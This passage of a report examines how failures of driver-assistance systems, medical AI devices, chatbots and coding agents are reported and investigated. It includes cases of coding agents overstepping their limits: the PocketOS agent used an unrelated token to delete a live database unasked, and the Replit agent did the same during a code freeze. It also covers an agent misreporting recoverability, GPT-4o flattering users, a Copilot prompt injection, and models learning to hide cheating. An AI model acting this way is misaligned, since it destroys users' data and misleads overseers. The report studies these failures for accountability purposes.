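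| Crashes per million miles | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Fleet A files 19 times as many reports as Fleet B. Dividing by distance narrows the gap, but Fleet A still looks almost twice as dangerous, when in fact it crashes half as often. If a fleet drives *m* miles, crashes *r* times per mile and detects a share *d* of its crashes, the number of reports is

$$m \times r \times d$$

Knowing the mileage therefore isn't enough to find *r*. An analyst also needs *d*, which the company itself may not know.

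A second source can help estimate the detection rate. If police files independently identified 20 of Fleet B's crashes and the company had reported five of them, its detection rate would be about 25%, and its ten reports would imply about 40 crashes. This works only if the company is no more likely to detect the crashes the police know about than other crashes, and if the police know that the automation was on. In the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB says that neither it nor the police could have established this without Ford's help.

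### How Ford learned of its own crashes

Ford found out about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford then reported both to NHTSA, as the order required.

The cars could send data to Ford, but Ford had not designed its data programs to detect reportable crashes. The programs did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. In the Philadelphia crash, the car's emergency-call feature called 911, but the crash data sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford relied mostly on people to tell it about crashes, and at least 92% of the incidents it reviewed came through its insurance service.

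Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025 and listed vehicle data as the source for only two. One was about a test vehicle, and the driver had reported the other crash, according to its description. Over the same period, Tesla filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, and listed vehicle data as the source for 83% of its own. No other carmaker filed more than 99, and nine filed fewer than ten each. Yet in the 2023 model year, more than half of the new cars from nine major manufacturers, not including Tesla, could steer and control their speed at the same time.

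The NTSB reasonably concludes that companies probably under-report Level 2 crashes. But better data transmission does not explain the whole difference between Tesla and Ford. Without the reports that came from vehicle data, Tesla would still have about 415 reports, nearly 12 times Ford's total. Tesla drivers may cover many more miles with the system on, or crash more often per mile, but the reports don't contain the data needed to distinguish between these explanations.

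The order also gives companies an incentive to collect less data. A carmaker that collects little data learns of fewer crashes, so it files fewer reports and looks safer without missing any deadline. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash. The technology is already common, because the European Union has required automatic crash notification in new models since 2018. The notification would also need to indicate whether the automation was on.

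### Tesla's late reports and missing labels

Tesla has also submitted some crash reports late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it had found numerous reports from the company about crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. At the time, reports were generally due one or five days after the company received notice of a crash. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025).

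NHTSA found another weakness while investigating how Tesla's FSD performs in fog and glare. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it was examining.

To find a reportable crash, a company has to learn that it happened and recognise that the automation was on. If it learned of 95% of reportable crashes and recognised that the automation was on in 80% of those, it would report only 76%. Better sensors would not correct the crashes it had wrongly recorded as happening with the automation off.

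### Reports on medical devices

The FDA's rules cover some near misses as well as actual harm. A manufacturer must normally report within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

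*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Of these, 16% described actual harm and 66% described a hazard that could have led to harm. In 82% of the reports, the main contributor was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, rather than with the algorithm. Problems with how people used the device made up 7% of the reports but were about four times as likely to involve harm. That last result rests on roughly 19 reports, so it does not reliably estimate the danger, but it is a reason to look more closely at how people use these devices.

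These reports rarely establish what caused an injury. The FDA warns that they may be incomplete or unverified, and that filing one is not an admission that the device was at fault. Suppose a program marks a scan as clear, a radiologist agrees, and the patient turns out to have a tumour. To decide whether the program contributed, an investigator would need the original scan, the software version, and some idea of whether the radiologist would have spotted the tumour unaided. The nursing experiment suggests this last question matters, because misleading predictions made people worse at cases they could otherwise handle.

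Many such errors are probably never reported to the FDA. A burning smell from a scanner is obviously a device fault, but a missed tumour looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis and may be discovered years later at a different hospital.

### Databases built from news

No regulator collects reports on every kind of AI system, so researchers often turn to public databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Members of the public submit news reports, and editors group those about the same event. The AIAAIC Repository also accepts public submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news around the world in near real time.

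Incident databases differ in what they include. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, though its monitor also lists hazards. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD. The OECD's total is almost six times as large as the AI Incident Database's, although both cover failures around the world, so a database's size is a poor measure of how often AI fails.

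It isn't clear what should count as one incident. The Austin school district documented 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. A database editor could record these as one software fault or as 19 violations. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with how to count harm that a single model does to many people.

News coverage adds another bias, because journalists are more likely to write about a death, a famous company or a strange mistake than about a routine error. A rise in database entries may reflect more failures, more AI in use or more interest from editors.

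### Looking for oversight in news reports

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to examine whether organisations had followed existing rules and guidelines on what to do after deploying an AI system. They started with 1,365 records and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They then searched the reports for keywords that would indicate compliance with the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk.

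Researchers found no evidence of the monitoring described in the AI Act for 77.1% of the incidents. Among incidents where the Act's duty to report serious incidents seemed relevant, 82.9% showed no sign of a report. Organisations had withdrawn or suspended the system in 57.5% of cases, usually after outsiders noticed the harm. Of the 219 incidents that fell under the GDPR, 92.2% had too little public information to judge.

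Mumtaz and colleagues describe many of these cases as "non-compliant", which goes too far. A journalist writing about a harmful chatbot has little reason to mention the company's monitoring procedures, so a keyword search will miss monitoring that did take place. The AI Act was also adopted only in June 2024, so an incident in 2021 could not have breached it, and its monitoring duty applies only to high-risk systems. The percentages are a better measure of how little the public learns about oversight after something goes wrong.

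Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. In their most striking comparison, Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of those 24 as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of incidents that outsiders found. They acknowledge that well-run organisations may be more likely to monitor their systems, but the comparison has a more basic flaw. Their coding rule for this duty used the way an incident came to light as one of its indicators, so an incident found by internal monitoring was likely to count as evidence of monitoring by definition. The gap is therefore little evidence about whether monitoring improves anything else.

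### What organisations said they did

Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to incidents. They took one news article for each of their 9,705 entries and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, extract every action anyone took in response. They could classify the responses in 6,893 entries.

They started from a list of safety measures that researchers at MIT had compiled from published frameworks. Many real responses did not fit the list, so they added four categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial remedies, and denial. They also added incident investigation, and training and support, under the original categories. Together, these additions accounted for 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or about 40%. Frameworks written in advance evidently give too little coverage to lawsuits, bans and companies that dispute the problem.

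The categories are more useful than the percentages. The three databases overlap, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove duplicates before classifying the entries. Lawsuits and public apologies make the news, but a company can retrain a chatbot without telling anyone. The researchers counted nine separate actions from one article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, including an apology and a general statement that YouTube acts quickly when it finds such material. Neither fixes anything, and they do not claim to measure whether responses worked or even took place.

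The team tested the extraction on 100 articles, using a second language model to compare the results with the originals. The second model classified 86.7% of 375 statements as faithful. Most of the others left out a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim. Such omissions can turn "the company says it has fixed the fault" into "the company fixed the fault".

### Near misses and successful handovers

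Sidhu and colleagues reviewed laws, standards and proposals for handling AI incidents, rather than the incidents. They identify 17 open problems in how organisations define, classify, monitor, report and analyse incidents, and call the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap. They note that mature high-risk industries systematically record near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

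Automatic detection alone would not fill the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Reporting forms also differ in how they cover causes. On the European Commission's draft template, companies describe what went wrong and the likely cause, while the OECD's framework also lists overreliance and human error as possible factors. A specific question about overreliance would help investigators find failed handovers, but a company's first answer is only an opinion until someone examines the evidence.

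NHTSA has considered asking carmakers to report near misses, successful automated interventions and total mileage, but has decided against all three for now. It describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies, and says the extra data would increase the burden on industry. It can request mileage once it opens an investigation, as it did with Tesla in July.

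The order has worked as an early warning. Crash reports filed under it prompted the FSD investigation, and seven of the nine crashes NHTSA identified had reached the agency through the order or the news. If reports are detailed enough, a regulator can notice that several cars have hit something in fog or glare without warning the driver, even without a crash rate. It also needs the power to demand any details the reports leave out.

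Like crash investigations, the reports leave out successful handovers, so ten failures could come from 20 takeover requests or from 20 million.

NHTSA's concern about the burden is reasonable if each event needs its own report. The agency estimates that a crash report takes two hours to prepare, and at that rate a million takeover requests a year would take two million hours to report. But companies could instead send monthly totals of how many requests their cars made, how many drivers responded in time, and how many cars had to stop by themselves. A carmaker whose vehicles already transmit this information could produce the totals automatically, and regulators could then compare the failures they see with the total number of requests.

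## Logs and company post-mortems: failures of chatbots and AI agents

A chatbot or AI agent leaves a detailed written record, because its instructions, replies and commands are all text. But a company usually holds that record and may have no duty to share it, and even a complete record may not show why the software acted as it did.

### Why these failures are hard to reconstruct

Most chatbots and agents run on a language model, which writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, usually with some randomness. The same request can therefore lead to different actions on different runs. If an agent makes a particular mistake with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replays is

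$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a mistake happens once in 1,000 runs, an investigator who replays the task 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, they would need about 3,000 replays. A mistake this rare still matters if people give the agent similar tasks millions of times.

A replay also needs the same model, and developers often update or withdraw their models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Anyone who tested GPT-4o a month later got a different version under the same name.

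The cause may also lie in the user's own files. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased a database holding years of course data when the engineer Alexey Grigorev used the agent to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish real systems from duplicates it could safely delete. The same request on a correctly configured laptop might have caused no trouble.

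Finally, logs can be deleted before anyone investigates. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements that the developer will store nothing unless the law requires it. The flight recorders of Air France flight 447 still held their data when search teams recovered them after 23 months, but most chat logs would have been deleted by then.

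### From the agent's error back to its causes

Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from aviation, in which investigators trace an accident from an individual's error back to the conditions that made it likely. For agents, they begin with *cognitive errors*, which they sort by the step that went wrong. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation) or fail to recognise that a subscription charges customers repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles failed payments (action execution). These labels describe behaviour and do not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

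*Contextual factors* are the circumstances that set off the error. The user's request may be vague, or a tool may give the agent more access than the job requires. A web page may contain a *prompt injection*, text written to hijack an agent that reads it.

*System factors* are features of the agent that are the same for every user. They include its training, its *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions) and its *scaffolding* (the code that connects the model to users and tools). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

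Investigators need different records for each part:

| Record | What it contains | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, timestamps | All three |
| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, change logs, training methods, access to the model for replays | Mainly system factors; settings and access also help with the other two |
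| Tool information | What each tool could do, who granted access, the tool's state before and after, errors | Contextual factors |

Logs can contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues would put only redacted extracts in an incident report, along with the exact model version and a description of the tools. Developers would keep the full records for investigators who request them.

A case study of Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why the full records matter. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public documents do not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the instructions from a user's request, or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. The first problem calls for clearer separation between trusted and untrusted text, and the second for a model that refuses more reliably.

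Nobody appears to have tested the framework in an investigation with full access to a developer's records, but it can still help organise the public evidence about an incident.

### The PocketOS deletion

According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts, so outsiders can compare them.

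PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when its credentials did not match. It found a *token*, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway one command, which deleted the storage volume holding the live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

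PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that the token could also delete data. The backups seemed to be gone too, so the company restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the command and the token's broad access. He adds that Railway later recovered all the data, which Tom's Hardware also reported.

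| Type of cause | What the public evidence shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| System | Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but the deletion went through | Whether the guardrails were on, and whether they covered commands sent to an outside service |
| Contextual | A token with access to the whole account lay in a readable file, and Railway's interface for programs offered no undo | What the agent had read about the volume |
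| Cognitive | The agent deleted the volume although nobody had asked it to | Whether it had information showing that the volume held live data |

Railway's records can show which command arrived, when, and with which token, but not what led the agent to send it. To find that out, an investigator would need the activity log from Cursor, including everything the agent read and wrote before the deletion. If the agent treated the volume as test data, clearer labels might prevent a repeat. If it had already read that the data were live, labels would not help, and the software should have blocked the command until a person approved it.

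On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that customers would now have 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its programming interface. This protects the data whatever the agent's error was, so Railway did not need to settle that question before making its own system safer. The change does not make the same agent safer on other companies' systems.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain why it had deleted the data. The agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test system, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as an admission, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

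The model's reply is weak evidence of why it issued the command. The model wrote the reply afterwards, based on the text of the conversation and a question that implied it had done wrong. It had no record of the computation that produced the command, so it could only construct a plausible explanation. Even reasoning that a model writes before it acts can omit factors that influenced the answer, as Mirsky and colleagues note. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment which found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating.

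The safety rule quoted in the confession forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on the version history of code. The deletion command went to Railway instead, so it's doubtful that the agent broke the rule as written. The published wording may also be inexact, since Gizmodo noticed unexplained oddities in its punctuation and spacing.

An agent can also be wrong about simple facts. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes.

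OpenAI has experimented with training a model to report its own bad behaviour, and the model does so "most of the time", according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*. The reports could help investigators spot problems, but an investigator who has only the report can't tell whether the model left out any bad behaviour.

An agent's confession is best used as a list of leads to check. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation and that it had "guessed". An activity log would show whether it had read the documentation, but no log could confirm that it guessed.

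### Checking a company's post-mortem

A *post-mortem* is a company's own account of a failure. Railway's contains admissions that are more credible because they count against the company. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make clear how much access each type gave, and that the programming interface had no undo even though the dashboard already had a 48-hour one.

The support thread *Postgress volume lost* supports the second admission. In it, another customer asked for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. The post-mortem doesn't mention this earlier loss. It also doesn't explain how Railway recovered PocketOS's data if such deletions were permanent, though it says that the company keeps separate disaster backups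 and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

The two companies also disagree about what Railway's tokens can do. Crane writes that every token has unlimited permissions, while Abdelwahab lists types restricted to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab is right that a token restricted to the test environment would have protected the live data. But these types only limit where a token works, and only the system for third-party apps also limits which actions it can take. Crane is therefore still right to complain that a token for managing web addresses could delete a database.

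Some of Railway's reassurances deserve more doubt. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's built-in agent submits all destructive operations for the user's review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer posting as johanstivenrengifo reported that the agent deleted a database and its disk when asked to analyse a connection error. Nobody has verified the report, and the customer later marked it as solved without explanation.

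Customers can check the main repair themselves by deleting a test volume and trying to restore it. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update was much harder to check. OpenAI wrote that changes to how it used user feedback, memory and newer data had each looked beneficial but might have caused the flattery in combination, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues. Users could see the flattery and its disappearance, but they could not test that explanation. A proper test would require training and comparing eight versions of the model, one for each possible combination of the three changes. Only OpenAI had the data and the earlier model needed for this. Its wording was suitably cautious, but the account remains a hypothesis from the company responsible.

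### Controls that covered less than people thought

In a case separate from PocketOS and Replit, another coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions (folders that point to other folders), according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

To learn how people lose control of coding agents, Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 incidents from public problem reports about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI:

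| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it | 5 |
| The user did not know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 |
| The user understood an enforced control correctly, and it failed | 3 |

One Claude Code user had put safety rules in a project folder. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool, but the agent edited files with shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It corrupted a file without loading the rules, and the damage reached the backups before anyone noticed. In one of the three outright failures, a Gemini CLI user had set up rules against dangerous commands. The program listed 14 of them as active, but the agent still deleted a branch of the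 user's code twice.

The PocketOS rules were written instructions, which a model might not follow. Crane now argues that protection must come from the systems that receive an agent's commands.

Open source code makes some of these failures easier to explain. Codex users found that resuming an interrupted task could display an old history, so they risked repeating finished work. They traced the problem to how the program reads its saved records, and Yan confirmed in the code that it could not read a usage figure stored as 82.0 instead of a whole number. A Codex maintainer pointed to a fix for the same fault. Like the rules in MCAS, this was ordinary code that a person could read, even though a language model was doing the work around it. But Yan could confirm a cause in the code for only three of the 30 incidents, and a maintainer confirmed one more. The rest depend on users' accounts or on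 someone reproducing the problem.

None of the users reported noticing a problem before the agent acted, and 16 noticed only after the damage. This is partly because Yan included only incidents with real consequences, which leaves out most of the mistakes that people caught in time. Yan also coded all the cases alone and warns against treating the counts as rates.

### When an agent should stop and ask

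An agent that stops to ask is usually handing over a decision, and it can often wait safely for the answer. This makes asking cheaper than it is for a moving car. A simple rule is to ask when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* the chance that the person catches the mistake, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of asking. This resembles the rule for learning to defer, with the size of the loss added. Take a deletion that would cost $50,000 if it were wrong, a person who catches half of such mistakes, and a question that uses $5 of that person's time. The agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above one in 5,000. If an undo button cuts the loss to $100, it needs to ask only when the chance is above 10%.

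Irreversible actions therefore need the most caution, but an agent can't always tell which actions are irreversible. Before May 2026, a Railway customer could undo a deletion made in the dashboard but not the same deletion made by a program. An agent that can't tell whether an action can be undone should assume it's irreversible.

A missing permission is another reason to stop. When its credentials did not match, the PocketOS agent searched for a token that worked, though it could have asked for the right credentials. A rejected credential may be a simple error or a sign that the agent is not supposed to have access, and only the owner can say which.

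An agent should also ask for clarification when its instructions are unclear or conflicting. One of the Gemini CLI users in Yan's study told the agent, in effect, to leave recent files alone and delete old ones after showing a list of them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, which had no backup. A commenter pointed out that the unpunctuated request could be misread, which is a good reason to ask before deleting anything.

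Questions about what the user wants work best when the agent asks them early. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gave coding agents incomplete requirements from a simulated client and compared asking all questions before writing code with asking throughout. It tested two models on 100 tasks each. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent asked all its questions first, and seven succeeded only when it could keep asking. With the other, the counts were 29 and three. Asking early doesn't help with surprises such as a rejected credential, which the agent can ask about only when they arise.

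An agent can also act unsafely after a user tells it to stop. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" while the agent was making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. After being told to stop, an agent should take no further action until the user has seen what has changed.

### How often agents ask and people interrupt

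The best usage data come from Anthropic's study of its own product, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often users interrupted a turn, the stretch of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

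Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That interpretation is plausible for a long programming task, but watching and stepping in would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. The interpretation also assumes that people are watching. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that made its user's computer unusable. The user, Buck Shlegeris, wrote that he had walked away and forgotten the agent was running.

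*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in other ways, such as correcting it, in 45.7%. Users therefore raised most problems after the agent had finished a turn.

The two studies can both be right about how often agents ask for clarification, though they seem to disagree. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues write that agents "rarely stop to ask", although about 69% of their data come from Claude Code. An agent that asked a question in one turn out of ten would ask more often than people interrupt it, but still fairly rarely. The developers who shared their sessions may also differ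 from typical users.

When Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches, 12% to request missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 65% of the developers surveyed wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The 11% is a share of stops, not of dangerous actions, so these figures do not show that agents ask too rarely. A count of the irreversible actions agents took without asking would be more useful.

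Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents using its models, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only before those actions would ask about once in 125 actions, which most people could tolerate. But Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the whole system, and the PocketOS case shows how easily an outsider could misjudge whether an action can be undone.

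When an agent asks for approval too often, people start approving requests without reading them. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calls this confirmation fatigue. One remedy is to have software review the agent's actions and involve the user only when necessary. Cursor reports that its version interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats, while some of its business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Fewer interruptions are only good if the dangerous actions still reach a person. Willison prefers Claude Code's similar "auto mode" to constant approvals, but notes that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of the cases considered.

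### Referring a chatbot user to human help

A chatbot may also need to involve a person when a user's message suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The model itself or a separate detection program can trigger a referral. The chatbot then usually encourages the user to seek help and gives the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. This is a weak form of handover because the user has to make the call, and the crisis worker who answers knows nothing about the conversation.

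False alarms are one reason not to alert a person automatically. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people at risk and 8 million who were not, so only one alert in eight would be correct. Showing those 8 million people a helpline number does little harm, but sending them all to crisis workers would overwhelm the service. In September 2025, OpenAI began having trained staff review possible emergencies involving teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and the staff may notify the parents.

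Lawsuits have challenged whether giving a suicidal user a helpline number is enough. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet nobody intervened. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These are the two sides' claims, not findings. If both are accurate, the software detected the danger and repeatedly told him to seek help, but no person took over. OpenAI had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so an investigator would need the whole chat history and the record of flags, not just a few messages.

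California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, but the law does not require them to put the user in contact with a person. They must also have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. From July 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue.

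There is little evidence on whether referrals work. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a new model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for its predecessor. Those figures measure the chatbot's responses and don't show whether anyone got help. California's annual count of referrals will have the same weakness, since a company can count referrals without knowing whether anyone called. A better test would randomly offer some users a phone number and others a button that connects them directly to a counsellor. It would then compare how many in each group reach a counsellor and, with their consent, how they are doing weeks later.

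## How accident findings have become rules for vehicles

The NTSB can establish why a car crashed but cannot order changes to the car. It sends recommendations to those who can, then grades and publishes their responses. It began making recommendations about partial automation after the 2016 Williston crash, so there is now almost a decade of responses to examine.

### What the Board asked for

A recommendation stays open while the Board still expects action, and closes when the recipient has acted, when the Board gives up, or when a new request replaces it. The Board also rates each response as acceptable or unacceptable. Recipients can argue for a grade, as NHTSA (2020) did when it asked for one of its replies to count as acceptable. The main requests stood as follows in April 2026, according to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* and its report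 on the two BlueCruise crashes:

| Year | Request | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Define the data needed to understand automation's role in a crash | Department of Transportation | Closed, unacceptable, replaced |
| 2017 | Make new cars record those data | NHTSA | Closed, unacceptable, replaced |
| 2017 | Require reports of crashes and of miles driven with automation on | NHTSA | Closed, unacceptable, replaced |
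| 2017 | Stop systems from running where they were not designed to | Six carmakers | Open, acceptable |
| 2017 | Find a better way to sense whether drivers are engaged | Six carmakers | Open, acceptable for five and unacceptable for one |
| 2019 | Require safety reports from companies testing driverless cars, and evaluate them | NHTSA | Open, unacceptable |
| 2020 | Investigate Tesla's Autopilot for defects | NHTSA | Open, acceptable |
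| 2020 | Develop a standard for driver monitoring, then require it | NHTSA | Closed, acceptable, replaced |
| 2020 | Check how well the safety reports cover school buses | NHTSA | Open, unacceptable |

The grades partly reflect effort. NHTSA earned an "acceptable" for driver monitoring because it was doing research, although the United States still had no standard six years after the request. The Board had also asked SAE, the engineering society, to help write one. NHTSA told the Board that SAE had shown no interest, and the Board closed its request to SAE without getting a reply.

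The requests about data had the worst outcome. In December 2024, NHTSA improved its rule on *event data recorders*, the devices that save a car's last moments before a crash. It extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten. But the rule still doesn't require any data about automation. NHTSA had planned to start work on adding some, then dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB calls this inaction "alarming", and its own investigations have been short of automation data. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, and in Philadelphia it saved only two seconds. Investigators got most of their other information about the automation from data Ford had chosen to record.

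The European Union has required more since July 2022, when new car models had to start recording the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems. It extended the requirement to all new cars two years later. The technology clearly exists, so the American delay is due to priorities.

The Board did not repeat its request for mileage when it replaced its old recommendations. That request had been part of the 2017 request for crash reports, much of which NHTSA later met with its crash-reporting order. The Board still judged NHTSA's response unacceptable when it closed the 2017 request, because the order does not require cars to record data about the automation, ensure that companies learn of their crashes, or give investigators ready access to the data. The order does not cover mileage either.

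### How a board without power gets results

Publicity is one way to press carmakers to act on accident findings. By October 2021, five of the six carmakers had told the Board how they would act on its 2017 requests, but Tesla had not, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. The Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, then wrote to Elon Musk to ask for action, as Krisher (2021) reported in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*.

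Other organisations can also use the Board's findings. In 2020, the Board asked NHTSA to investigate Autopilot, and in December 2023 a NHTSA investigation led to the recall of two million Teslas. NHTSA might have investigated anyway, because it was receiving its own crash reports. But the Board had already published the argument that foreseeable misuse could count as a safety defect, and NHTSA had the power to seek a recall on that basis.

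Ford is a less obvious example. It made no cars with partial automation in 2017, so the Board did not send it the original requests. Ford's BlueCruise system still had many of the safeguards the Board had requested from other carmakers. Competition and safety ratings may explain this just as well as the recommendations do. The two fatal crashes then showed that a company can adopt a recommended safeguard and still leave large gaps in it.

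Recommendations have had the least effect where the recipient must write a binding rule, and even an act of Congress may not be enough. A November 2021 law gave the Department of Transportation three years to require new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving. In January 2024, NHTSA asked for comments and received more than 18,000. It expected to finish analysing them by November 2026, two years after the deadline for the rule, and had set no date for a proposal. This delay is directly relevant to one of the Board's own cases, because the Philadelphia driver had been drinking.

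Automatic emergency braking is an example of this process working, though slowly. In 2015, the Board asked NHTSA to test braking systems in realistic crash conditions. NHTSA issued a rule in May 2024, and most new cars must comply by September 2029. These cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least start braking at speeds up to about 90 mph.

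That rule would have covered both BlueCruise crashes. The Board calculated that a car would need to start braking 146 feet (45 metres) away to stop from 62 mph. If the San Antonio car had braked equally hard from that distance at 74 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. In a study the Board cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. So the rule could save many lives even at speeds where it does not require a full stop.

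### The 2026 requests

On 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to three recipients and asked for answers within 90 days:

- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle.
- NHTSA should require new cars with partial automation to notify their makers of reportable crashes, to record data about the automation, and to monitor drivers better.
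- Ford should improve its driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and set tighter limits on speeding.

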